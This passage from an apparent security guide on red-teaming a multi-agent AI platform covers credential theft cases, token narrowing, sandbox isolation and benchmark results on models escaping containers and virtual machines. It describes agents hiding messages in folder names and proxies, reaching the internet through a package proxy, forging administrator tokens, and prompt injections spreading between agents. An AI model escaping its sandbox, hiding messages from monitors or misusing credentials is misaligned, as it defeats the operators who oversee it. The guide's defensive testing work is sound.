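The test agents should put markers in names as well as contents, since OpenAI's agents wrote messages in folder names after the July rebuild. The team should search for the markers again after agents restart, to catch any kept in saved memory, and repeat the whole test whenever it adds or rebuilds a shared service. For each undeclared channel, the team can remove the store, give each tenant a separate copy, or accept the channel and monitor it.

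This test finds only text, but agents can also communicate in other ways. Suppose a package downloads faster when another agent has already fetched it. One agent can then send a single bit by fetching the package or not, and another can read that bit by timing its own download. This is far too slow for a long prompt injection, but it would be enough for a prearranged signal.

### Which defences help most

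Typed messages replace free prose with fixed fields. For example, the web agent might return a supplier number, a price and one of eight status codes. The status code carries only three bits, too few to hold an instruction.

Some evidence for this comes from two software-development systems that He and colleagues attacked. In MetaGPT, an attack that altered the messages to any one of four agents succeeded 76% to 100% of the time. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the agents acting as chief executive and chief product officer, which the researchers attribute to the fixed goal and output that ChatDev sets for each phase. It worked 45% to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer, which both take part in writing code. The two systems differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison. But the fact that ChatDev's two executives don't write code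 can't fully explain why the attack failed through them, since it succeeded at least 90% of the time through MetaGPT's product manager, which doesn't write code either.

Typed messages are weakest where a field has to hold prose, such as a summary of a contract clause, but even a correctly typed price can be false. A2A messages can also carry extra metadata, and the specification recommends that receivers ignore fields they don't recognise. Having the bus remove those fields would be safer, because an ignored field can still end up in a log or a model's context.

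Per-topic permissions control who can write to and read each named stream, or topic, on the bus. For example, a web agent could publish prices but not assignments. A mesh of twenty agents has 380 one-way connections, while a star has 38, so even simple permissions remove most of the routes. Ordinary software can enforce them. They help against forgery, misrouting and hostile text, but they don't stop hostile text on a topic that the agent is allowed to use.

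Provenance labels record where each piece of text came from. Software has to attach them, because a compromised agent could label its own text as trusted. When an agent combines several sources, its output should get the label of the least trusted one. On a platform that reads the web, most text will soon count as untrusted, and a rule that blocks all such text would stop the buyer's price comparison. Telling a model about the label is also a weak defence, since the model may still follow instructions in the text. Labels are more useful when software uses them to enforce a narrow rule, such as preventing text from a web page from becoming an assignment to run code.

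Rate limits are easy to add and keep one tenant from flooding others with requests, but they do little to stop one agent from persuading another. In Unit 42's second demonstration, the log contains only four extra actions between the request for news and the reply, too few for any sensible limit to block.

For the example platform, topic permissions and typed fields are probably the best place to start, because both still work after an agent has been fooled. Unit 42's first recommendation is to have a person confirm important actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence. This would have stopped the share purchase but not the leak in the first demonstration, where the financial assistant only answered questions.

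## How does a stolen or shared credential spread a breach?

Controls on the message bus limit what a compromised agent can tell other agents, but its credentials determine what it can do in the file store, the mailbox and every other system it uses. An attacker can also copy a credential and keep using it from another computer after the agent has stopped. How far a breach spreads depends mostly on where the platform keeps its credentials and how much each one permits.

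### Where agents get their authority

The simplest way to give an agent a key is to put it in an environment variable, which any program in the agent's sandbox can read. The key is usually an API key, a password for programs that stays valid until someone replaces it. Tool servers often keep these keys in configuration files, and Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warns that automatic backups may copy those files to cloud storage.

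A gateway holds the keys to outside services and calls those services for the agents. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, gives a company a single address for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Each agent has only a key to the gateway, and the operator can limit what that key may do.

A user can also authorize an agent through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's behalf without their password. The program gets an access token, which often expires within hours, and sometimes a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens over a much longer period. The Model Context Protocol has supported OAuth since March 2025, but GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed credentials, reported in October 2025 that most tool servers still used long-lived keys.

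The platform can instead give each running agent its own identity for a few minutes at a time. The credential service checks which agent is requesting a token and what task it has, then signs a token for that task alone. The agent has to request a new one when the token expires.

On the example platform, these methods would give an attacker the following.

| Source of authority | After taking one agent | After taking the service behind it |
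|---|---|---|
| Keys in environment variables | Every key in that agent's environment, until someone replaces it | The keys of all 200 agents, from the system that starts them |
| Gateway | Use of the gateway within that agent's limits | The keys for every model and tool provider |
| Token delegated by a user | Whatever that user allowed, for as long as the tokens last | The tokens of every user at all ten tenants |
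| Short-lived identity | That agent's current permissions, for minutes | The ability to issue tokens in any agent's name |

Gateways and short-lived identities greatly reduce the damage from a compromised agent, but they do little if the central service is compromised. A gateway may increase the damage in that case. SC Media quotes a warning that LiteLLM also handles prompts and model responses, so an intruder there might be able to rewrite the responses sent to every agent.

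Short token lifetimes mainly protect against an attacker who has copied a token but no longer controls the agent. They help less if the attacker still has control, because the agent can keep requesting new tokens.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

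The attacker had first entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The Record reports that this access lasted from March to June. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attackers used genuine tokens, so they did not need a flaw in Salesforce.

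Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of the attack on its account. The attacker logged in on 12 August, spent several days studying how Cloudflare's support system worked, and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August. Cloudflare began its response on 23 August, eleven days after the first login, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the problem.

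The attacker had searched the stolen data for more credentials, so revoking the Drift tokens did not end the danger. Customers had pasted keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in them. It replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, issued new secrets and began changing them weekly.

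The first estimate of the breach's scope was too low. Google's 26 August report repeated Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. The email tokens had apparently kept working for about a week after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce ones.

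### Two attacks on LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it prepared a release. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so it ran a compromised one. Every step of the release process shared one environment, whose variables included long-lived publishing keys, so the scanner could read keys it did not need.

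This was possible because an earlier revocation had been incomplete. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), Trivy's maker had discovered a leak and tried to replace the affected credentials, but left the attackers a way back in.

The malicious code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from each machine that installed it. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, reported more than 119,000 downloads in its *Incident Report* (2026). The first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes.

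PyPI's figure for the length of the exposure fits the download count better than LiteLLM's estimate of about 40 minutes. Over 40 minutes, 119,000 downloads would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with the package's average of about 1,700. The number of victims is unknown because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advised anyone who had run either version to replace every secret on the machine. Removing the package would not have been enough, because the attackers might already have had the secrets. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pinned its packages to specific versions.

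The example platform's package proxy could prevent most such attacks by blocking any version less than three days old. PyPI recommends this kind of delay, with a faster route for security fixes.

A month later, an attacker targeted the gateways themselves. LiteLLM's key-checking program had an SQL injection flaw that let anyone who could reach a gateway query its database without logging in. According to Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update*, the company learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme. LiteLLM released a fix on 19 April, before it disclosed the flaw publicly.

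According to The Hacker News (2026), the first recorded attack came on 26 April, within 36 hours of publication. The attacker went straight to the tables of provider keys and settings and ignored those listing users and teams. Sysdig, the security company that recorded the activity, called a successful theft "closer to a cloud-account compromise than a typical web-app SQL injection". The Hacker News does not report how many gateways lost keys. The American cybersecurity agency CISA later told federal agencies to install the fix by 11 May.

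### What researchers found at Smithery and Moltbook

The cases of Smithery and Moltbook were discoveries by security researchers, who reported the faults to the companies.

Smithery hosts tool servers that it builds from code its users submit. In June 2025, GitGuardian found a path traversal flaw, where a program accepts a location outside the folder it is supposed to use. A hostile submission could read the build system's files, including one with a token for fly.io, Smithery's cloud provider.

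The build system needed the token only to store container images. But fly.io used the same type of token for controlling machines, and this one had permission to do both. It gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them tool servers, and GitGuardian confirmed that someone holding the token could run commands on them. The researchers also recorded the traffic to one server and saw a customer's key for a search service.

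GitGuardian found the flaw on 10 June and told Smithery on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so replacing one token was enough. After a real attack, thousands of customers might have needed new keys from hundreds of other services, and Smithery could not have issued those keys.

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Its web pages contained a database key, which is safe to publish if the database restricts who can read each row, but Moltbook's database did not. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone on the internet could read and change its data, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people.

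Some of the agents' private messages contained OpenAI keys, so Moltbook's fault could have given strangers access to OpenAI accounts, although OpenAI had done nothing wrong. If an agent on the example platform can write a key into a message, the message store needs as much protection as the credential service.

Wiz reported the fault late on 31 January 2026. Moltbook needed four repairs over about three hours because Wiz kept finding more exposed data. Wiz doesn't say whether Moltbook replaced the 1.5 million tokens. If it didn't, anyone who had already copied them could still use them. At least one other researcher had found the fault independently, so an attacker might have too.

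Cloudflare, Smithery and Moltbook each learned of their exposure from someone else. These are well-known cases and may be worse than average, but they suggest that operators shouldn't count on noticing a theft quickly. Operators should limit each credential in advance and practise revoking it.

### One token and three agents

Suppose the furniture maker's buyer logs in and gives the platform a token that lasts eight hours. The token lets the platform read and edit all the company's files, send email as the buyer and place orders. The lead agent assigns a contracts agent to find the agreed prices in 40 timber contracts. One contract is a scanned image, so the contracts agent calls a third agent, the scan reader, to extract the text.

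If each agent passes on the buyer's token, all three can do everything the buyer can. Each agent has a smaller job than the one before it, so the gap between what it needs and what it can do grows at every step. The scan reader has the smallest job, and it reads a document that a supplier wrote. An attacker who takes control of the scan reader through hidden text in that document can edit contracts, send email and order timber.

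Token exchange avoids this by replacing the token at every step. The credential service keeps the buyer's token and gives the lead agent a narrower one. The lead agent sends that token to the contracts agent with its request. The contracts agent presents it to the credential service, along with proof of its identity, and receives a token for reading the 40 files. When the contracts agent needs help with the scan, it requests a token that covers only that file. The scan reader can exchange this token in the same way.

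| Agent | With the buyer's full token | With narrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | Everything the buyer can do, for eight hours | Ask the contracts agent about 40 contracts, for 30 minutes |
| Contracts agent | Everything the buyer can do, for eight hours | Read 40 contracts, for ten minutes |
| Scan reader | Everything the buyer can do, for eight hours | Read one contract, for two minutes |

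Each narrowed token also specifies its audience, the one service that may accept it. The file store would refuse the lead agent's token because only the contracts agent may accept it. This restriction also stops a malicious tool server from using a token it receives to access other services.

The scope of a token is the list of actions it permits. To make sure that scope can only shrink, the credential service can apply one rule:

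new scope = scope requested ∩ scope of the token presented ∩ scope allowed for the agent's role

The symbol ∩ means an action must be on all three lists. No series of exchanges can then produce a token with wider scope than the buyer's. A new token must also expire no later than the one it came from. The standard for these exchanges, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, lets the issuer decide how much a new token permits, so a platform can follow the standard and still give every agent the buyer's full permissions.

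With narrowed tokens, an attacker who controls the scan reader can read a contract the scan reader already had open. The attacker can still report a false price.

Narrowing each token's permissions protects least at the top of the chain. The lead agent's token has to cover everything the agents below it will need, so an attacker who controls the lead agent can still get the text of all 40 contracts. Narrowing also depends on a list of what the task requires. If the orchestrator's model writes that list, a false report may cause it to request more files, up to the limit of the buyer's own permissions. It would be safer to use fixed lists for common tasks and have the buyer confirm anything unusual.

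An agent that works on two jobs at once can also combine two narrow tokens. If one token lets it read contracts and the other lets it send email, it can email a contract to a stranger, which neither token alone would allow. Giving each job a new agent prevents this combination.

Anyone who copies a narrowed token can use it until it expires. Cloudflare recommends restricting connections from outside services to known network addresses and binding them to a session. The platform can also tie a token to a private key held outside the agent's sandbox, so a copied token is useless without the key.

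### Claims to test

The example platform's operator might make five claims about its credentials. A red team can test each claim with accounts and keys created for the exercise.

- A token works only for its own task and tenant. The testers take a valid token from one of the furniture maker's agents and try it on another file, at another service and for another tenant. Every attempt should fail, including any made after the task has ended.
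- No agent can obtain a wider scope. From one agent, the testers ask the credential service for more than the current token permits. They then try again through a second agent with a different role, and with a parent token that has expired.
- The key that signs tokens is out of reach of the agents. The testers start with full control of one sandbox and look for the key in files, backups and shared services. They also check whether they can get the credential service to sign a token of their choosing without ever seeing the key.
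- Revocation takes effect everywhere within a stated time, such as one minute.
- The operator can find copies of credentials in logs, caches and messages.

A copied signing key is the most serious failure, because it can be used to produce administrator tokens even after the original attack ends, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. Specialised hardware can sign tokens without revealing the key. An intruder who controls the credential service can still request signatures, but only until the operator shuts them out.

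### Testing revocation

If a service checks with the issuer every time it receives a token, revocation works almost immediately. Checking the token's signature locally is faster, but a revoked token may then work until it expires. Some services check with the issuer and cache the result for a few minutes. One platform may use all three methods, so the operator's control panel can show a token as revoked while the file store still accepts it.

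To measure how long a revoked token keeps working, the testers present a test token to every service that should accept it, revoke it, and then retry it on each service every second. The delay is the time from revocation until the last service refuses the token. If nine services refuse it within five seconds but the file store takes ten minutes, an attacker with a stolen token has ten minutes after revocation to copy files.

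The testers should also start a long export just before revoking the token, because some services check permission only when a job begins. Cloudflare's attacker needed just over three minutes to copy the support cases. A platform that takes five minutes to revoke a token could not have stopped that export, even with an immediate alarm. The attacker had spent several days exploring beforehand, which was a much better opportunity to stop the attack.

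Revocation has to include every token that came from the stolen one. If the operator revokes the buyer's token, the lead agent, the contracts agent and the scan reader should all lose access. Refresh tokens have to be revoked too, since a thief who keeps one can request a new access token. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access and refresh tokens for the Salesforce connection.

Testers can base a harder exercise on the LiteLLM attack. They choose one machine in a test copy of the platform and tell the operator to assume someone has copied everything on it. The operator has to list the affected credentials, replace them and get the legitimate agents working again. The testers then try every old credential and check whether they can use the old access to get any of the new ones. The last check matters because of what happened to Trivy's maker.

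Such an exercise may reveal that nobody knows what some of the keys are for. Operators often hesitate to revoke these keys because an important system might stop, so it is better to discover the problem in a planned test than during a breach.

A different test checks whether the operator can find every copy of a key. The testers create fake keys that open nothing but raise an alarm when anyone tries them. They give these to test agents, let the agents work for a week, and ask the operator to find all the copies. The testers know where they planted the keys, but copies may have spread to logs, saved memories, error reports and support requests. Cloudflare built its own search tools, which looked for the typical patterns of its keys and for unusually random text.

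Fake keys can stay in place after the exercise. Larsen and colleagues saw the Drift attacker search the stolen data for cloud keys, so a fake key in a support case might have revealed the theft as soon as the attacker tried to use it.

### What short lifetimes and central issuers cost

Short-lived tokens make agents depend on the credential service. Suppose each of the 200 agents renews its token halfway through the token's lifetime, and the service then fails for 30 minutes. The table compares three lifetimes and shows how long a copied token would work on average if nobody noticed the theft.

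| Token lifetime | Average time a copied token works | Agents that lose access during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours | 6 hours | 0 |
| One hour | 45 minutes | 0 |
| Ten minutes | 7.5 minutes | 200 |

These figures assume that the thief copies a token at a random moment and can't get another. With ten-minute tokens, the first agents would stop after five minutes and the last after ten. In the other rows, agents could finish work they had already started, but none could start a task that needed a new token.

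A one-hour lifetime seems reasonable for tokens used in ordinary tasks if every service also gets a fresh list of revoked tokens each minute. The agents would keep working through a half-hour outage, and the operator could usually block a stolen token within about a minute of discovering the theft. For tokens that can move money or change permissions, a lifetime of ten minutes or less is probably worth the extra outages.

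The list of revoked tokens can become unavailable as well. A service that cannot get it must either refuse every token or accept revoked ones too. A thief might cut off access to the list to keep using a stolen token, so the red team should do the same and check that each service responds as the operator expects.

A central issuer is also an attractive target. Attackers hit LiteLLM twice in about five weeks, and Sysdig notes that the April attacker could have used LiteLLM's public source code to find the right tables. The earlier calculation roughly required the gateway to be harder to compromise than one ordinary agent, and a gateway with a flaw that needs no login may not meet even that standard.

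The example platform could limit the worst-case damage by giving each tenant a separate credential service, with its own signing key and database. A stolen signing key would then work for twenty agents instead of 200. All ten services might run the same software and have the same flaw, so each tenant's agents should be able to reach only that tenant's service. An attacker who took over one agent could then use the flaw against only one service. Updating and monitoring ten services would take the operator more work, but probably less than replacing every tenant's credentials.

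The operator's staff also need a way to log in when the credential service is down, usually an emergency account. That account has wide permissions and its credential rarely changes, so the red team should look for copies of that credential too, and check that using it raises an alarm.

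## How well do sandboxes separate agents from the host, the network and one another?

Narrow credentials limit what an attacker can do through one agent, but only while that agent's code stays in its sandbox. Code that escapes to the host may be able to copy the credentials of every agent running there. A sandbox also has to control where the code can connect and keep it away from other agents' data, and it can do one of these jobs well and another badly. In July 2026, OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct internet connections as intended, but the agents reached the internet through the package proxy.

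### What a sandbox shares with its host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, which programs access through system calls. An ordinary container restricts what a program can see of the machine, but the program still makes system calls to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects every container on the host.

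gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the agent's code can reach much less of the host's kernel.

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. It still shares the processor with the host and depends on a host program to simulate its devices. Each simulated device adds code that might contain a flaw. Firecracker, whose virtual machines are called microVMs, keeps this program small by simulating only a few devices. Kata Containers also runs each container in a small virtual machine, but lets operators keep their usual container tools.

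Stronger isolation usually reduces speed or takes up more space. *Sandlock* (2026) compared Docker, the most common container software, with running programs directly on the machine, using a small workstation. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives figures for gVisor from a healthcare deployment. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many sandboxes the Chinese AI company DeepSeek fits on one machine. The three papers used different machines and workloads, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

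| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed | Most per machine at DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | About 24% fewer database requests per second than the bare machine | 3,200 |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, through far fewer calls | 2–5 milliseconds per new connection, and 20–40% on reading files in sequence | – |
| Firecracker microVM | The processor and a few simulated devices | Low hundreds of milliseconds to start | 800 |
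| Full virtual machine | The processor and many simulated devices | The highest overhead of DeepSeek's options | – |

The delays are small compared with the time a model takes to answer, which *Caging the Agents* puts at 0.5 to 3 seconds. Density matters more on a very large platform. DeepSeek has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once. At the table's maximum densities, that many containers would fit on about 119 machines, while that many microVMs would need 475. DeepSeek can pack sandboxes so tightly because each one is idle most of the time, while the model decides what to do next.

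The example platform's 200 agents would all fit on one of DeepSeek's machines, even as microVMs, so an operator of that size has little reason to accept weaker isolation to save money.

At DeepSeek, the program that requests a sandbox also chooses its type and sets its network rules. Huang and colleagues recommend containers for software engineering and general tool use, and microVMs for security-sensitive work. Letting the requesting program choose is reasonable when it is DeepSeek's own training software. If an orchestrator model makes the requests, a false report might lead it to request a weaker sandbox, so a red team should check whether the platform would refuse.

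### How often models escape from containers

The best measurements come from *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. It introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. In each task, a model runs in a container to which the researchers have added a known weakness, and it must read a secret file on the host. The host is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still isolated from real systems.

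Four tasks involve weaknesses in the software that manages containers across several machines, eight in the settings or software for running a container, and six in the kernel. An expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 (an obvious misconfiguration) to 5 (a flaw that would take a security professional an hour or two to exploit). Two other experts broadly agreed with the ratings. Every model had five attempts at each task.

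| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

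In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks. By the time Marchand and colleagues updated their paper a couple of months later, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 18 tasks at least once.

Part of the improvement came from longer runs. The last four models in the table could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the first two, and success generally rose with the number of tokens. Mythos Preview's lower score at level 4 probably doesn't mean much, because that level has only two tasks and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The levels also reflect how long a task would take a person, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

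Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox in all 14 of its failed escape attempts. Marchand and colleagues count these as failures, reasoning that a crash would attract attention and end the attempt. On a shared machine, however, a crash can itself be an attack. The newer models caused 75 crashes, 18 of which brought down the whole virtual machine serving as the host. On the example platform, a crash like that would stop every agent on the machine.

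A model can also score low because it is unwilling to continue. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5, but it gave up early in 92% of its failures and often asked for authorization. A red team that uses such a model as its attacker might conclude that a weak sandbox is safe.

These results show that a badly configured container offers very little protection against a current model. Many of the original runs cost about $1. The results do not measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained container, because the researchers planted a weakness every time, told the models to escape, gave them administrator rights inside the container in most tasks, and did not monitor them.

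Such misconfigurations are ordinary. The software company Red Hat warned in May 2026 that default security profiles often let an agent run any program and delete files. Kubernetes, the usual software for managing containers across a cluster of machines, also gives each group of containers a token for the Kubernetes control system by default. Most agents don't need that token, but an attacker could use it to move through the cluster.

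### Are virtual machines enough?

Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's NCSC to treat a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it. Their benchmark does not test virtual machines. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, a researcher with early access to GPT 5.6-Cyber asked the model to escape from one. The virtual machine ran on the widely used QEMU and KVM software and was the kind he would normally use as a sandbox.

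The model escaped three times. It first used recently disclosed bugs in the host's kernel. After the researcher installed every available update, it used public bugs whose fixes had not reached the packaged software or that nobody had classed as security problems. He then rebuilt QEMU from the latest source code, and the model found several unreported flaws. The second escape is the most worrying for ordinary operators, who might install every update and still be exposed.

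*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, even from something as harmless as a display. That supports Firecracker's approach of simulating few devices, but the test did not include Firecracker. The test also involved one person's development machine, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed elsewhere.

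A small virtual machine for each agent still seems the best default, because an attacker has fewer places to look for a flaw. But the operator should plan for an occasional escape, mainly by keeping other tenants' credentials off the host.

The invariant for the host is that code in a sandbox cannot read, change or stop anything on the host, even when it has full control inside the sandbox. Testers start with that control on a test copy of the platform and try to read a marker file on the host. Reading the file breaks the invariant, and so does crashing the host. The copy needs the same settings as the real platform, since one extra privilege or shared folder can undo the isolation. If the attacker is a model, it should have a large token budget and several attempts, because failure on a small budget is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

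### What lies behind an allowed destination

A sandbox usually has an allowlist of destinations it may contact. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that people tend to judge each entry by what data could leave through it, and forget what the destination itself can contact. An agent that takes over an allowed service also gains that service's connections.

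Suppose the example platform's allowlist contains only the package proxy, the message bus and the file store. The proxy can reach the whole internet, so a sandboxed agent that takes over the proxy, or only tricks it, can too.

Some destinations never appear on the list, such as the metadata service that cloud providers run. A machine can use this internal address to look up information about itself and often to obtain an access token. Code in a sandbox may be able to do the same if the operator has not blocked the address.

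GitLab, whose business is software for storing and building code, makes four recommendations:

- Block the functions of a proxy that a program installing packages never uses, such as administration, configuration and token renewal.
- Limit the proxy's own outbound connections to the package registries it serves.
- Monitor the proxy for unusual traffic, such as long connections, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any attempt to use an administrative function.
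- Treat every internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet.

The second recommendation is the most useful, because it can still work after an attacker controls the proxy, provided that a separate firewall enforces the limit. But it doesn't make the packages safe, because the malicious versions of LiteLLM came from an ordinary registry. Monitoring should also work better here than on most services, because package downloads vary so little. The fourth recommendation would mean a lot of work for the operator. On the example platform, the proxy, the message bus and the credential service would all need prompt updates and a check on every caller.

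None of the four deals directly with agents leaving messages for each other in the proxy. To prevent that, operators need to block every way a sandbox can store text there, including in folder names.

The allowlist can also be too coarse. Red Hat notes that the standard network rules in Kubernetes use IP addresses, which change often for online services, so operators need to filter by domain name. Even a domain name may be too broad, because an agent allowed to contact a code-hosting site for the furniture maker's repository could also send data to a stranger's repository there.

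Two designs restrict agents further. Red Hat plans to include OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that applies different network rules to each program inside it. The agent's main program could then reach a site that is blocked for a download tool started by a prompt injection. *Tracekit Box*, like Anthropic's credential proxy, keeps the real keys out of the sandbox. It gives the agent placeholders and inserts the keys only in requests whose destination exactly matches an approved one. The agent can still misuse an account at an approved destination.

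The network invariant is that a sandbox can contact only the destinations on its list and cannot make any of them contact something else for it. The testers set up their own server outside the list and try to get each allowed service to connect to it. A single connection breaks the invariant. Then, in a test copy, they take control of each allowed service in turn and record everything it can reach. The second test often matters more, because a service that resists misuse today may have an undiscovered flaw.

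### Trusted programs that open an agent's files

An agent can sometimes act outside its sandbox by writing a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later runs or reads its settings from. The agent is allowed to write the file, and it doesn't need to break the sandbox or contact anything.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven cases that the security company Pillar found in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar's chief executive wrote in SC Media that the company presented them at the Black Hat security conference that summer. The cases involve four kinds of mistake.

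In most of the cases, the computer carried out instructions in a project's settings. Cursor's Python extension, for example, ran outside the sandbox and started a copy of Python that the agent could change, because it was in the project folder. The designers were wrong to assume that confining an agent to the project folder would protect the rest of the machine, because developers' tools have long followed build and test instructions in a project's files.

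Docker's control service, which runs outside the sandbox with wide permissions, was another confused deputy. Agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach it and have it do things their sandboxes prohibited.

Codex also approved a Git command because its name suggested that it only displayed information, but with some options it could write files or start other programs. On Apple computers, Antigravity's sandbox blocked only a list of dangerous operations, and that list was incomplete.

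The vendors fixed five of the seven faults. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority, because an attacker would first have to persuade a user to trust a hostile project. That reason is fair for a company whose agents open only its own code, but much weaker for developers who routinely ask an agent to look at a stranger's project, which is one of the intended uses of these tools.

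Pillar sells a product that monitors for this kind of handover, and its report does not estimate how often the attacks would work. But the vendors' fixes confirm that most of the faults were real.

The same thing can happen on a platform with no human developers. On the example platform, the third agent's script produces a spreadsheet of timber prices. A virus scanner, a preview generator and a backup job may all open it, each with more permissions than the agent. The Hugging Face workers that processed uploaded datasets were programs of this kind. Running the agent in a microVM would not have protected them, since it is meant to let the finished file out.

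Cohen and colleagues recommend that, where possible, any helper program that acts on an agent's files should run under the agent's restrictions. They also want platforms to record whether a user, a downloaded project or an agent created each file, and to require approval when an agent changes automation outside the sandbox. The first measure is the strongest because it works even when nobody has realised that a type of file is dangerous. Approval is likely to become less effective in coding work, where agents change build settings so often that users may soon stop reading the requests.

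A suitable invariant is that no program gives an agent's file more authority than the agent had. To check it, the team first lists every program that opens the agents' output, including scheduled jobs. Testers then have an agent write harmless files that only record which program ran them and with what permissions. They should leave the files in place for several days, since an afternoon's test could miss a weekly backup. The invariant fails if any file runs outside the agent's limits.

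### Tenants on the same machine

An escape does the most damage when the host also runs other tenants' agents. If the example platform spreads its sandboxes over ten machines at random, each of the furniture maker's sandboxes will share a host with nineteen others, which will on average include agents from about eight of the nine other tenants. If each tenant had its own machine, no sandbox would share a host with another tenant's agents.

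In this example, giving each tenant a separate machine adds no cost, because each tenant's twenty agents exactly fill one. Real tenants are busy at different times, so some machines would stand idle while others were full. An operator could compromise by giving separate machines only to tenants with especially sensitive data.

DeepSeek's platform selects a machine by its health, hardware and current load. Those criteria make sense for one company's own work, but an operator with outside customers should also consider the tenant. Red Hat describes a stronger option, in which each tenant has a separate cluster with its own control system, so an intruder who gained control of one cluster would not automatically control the others.

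Dedicated machines don't help if one sandbox serves several tenants in succession. To save start-up time, DeepSeek runs short tasks in containers that it creates in advance and reuses. After each task it performs what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup". Anything the cleanup misses, such as a temporary file or a background process, could affect the next task. Reusing containers may be acceptable for DeepSeek's stateless jobs but would be a poor choice for customers who don't trust each other.

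A platform can create sandboxes in advance without weakening the isolation between tasks, provided it uses each one for a single task and then destroys it. Even if the platform started each sandbox on demand, a microVM that takes 0.2 seconds to start would add only 10% to the running time of a two-second script, and the delay would hardly matter for a ten-minute task.

### Shared stores of data

A shared cache can leak data between tenants even when nobody has wrongly marked a result as public. If the platform looks up saved answers by the question alone, and two tenants ask about their timber contracts in the same words, the second could receive the first tenant's answer. The lookup must also include the tenant.

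A vector store holds passages of text as lists of numbers and returns the passages closest in meaning to a question. When tenants share a store, every search needs a filter that excludes other tenants' passages. If one part of the program omits the filter, the furniture maker's agent may get a competitor's contract in its search results, and the results may look normal. Giving each tenant a separate store removes the need for the filter but means there are more stores to maintain.

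Saved memories carry the same risk. If the platform loads the wrong tenant's memory when an agent starts, the agent may reveal that tenant's preferences and act on them.

The random markers from the earlier test for undeclared channels work well for files and caches. They are less reliable for vector stores, because a search by meaning may never return a random string. Testers should instead plant a distinctive false fact, such as an unusual price from an invented timber supplier, and ask about that supplier from every other tenant's account.

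### Seven of sixteen production agents

The security company Casco spent up to 30 minutes testing each of 16 AI agents already in commercial use, and compromised seven of them. ZenML's *Red Teaming AI Agents* summarises a talk about the results.

One agent had tools that looked up people, chats and documents by their identifiers. The service behind it checked that each request came from a valid user, but not that the user was allowed to see the requested record. Casco found some users' identifiers in the company's product video and used them to retrieve other people's email addresses. The developers had apparently assumed that nobody would learn the identifiers.

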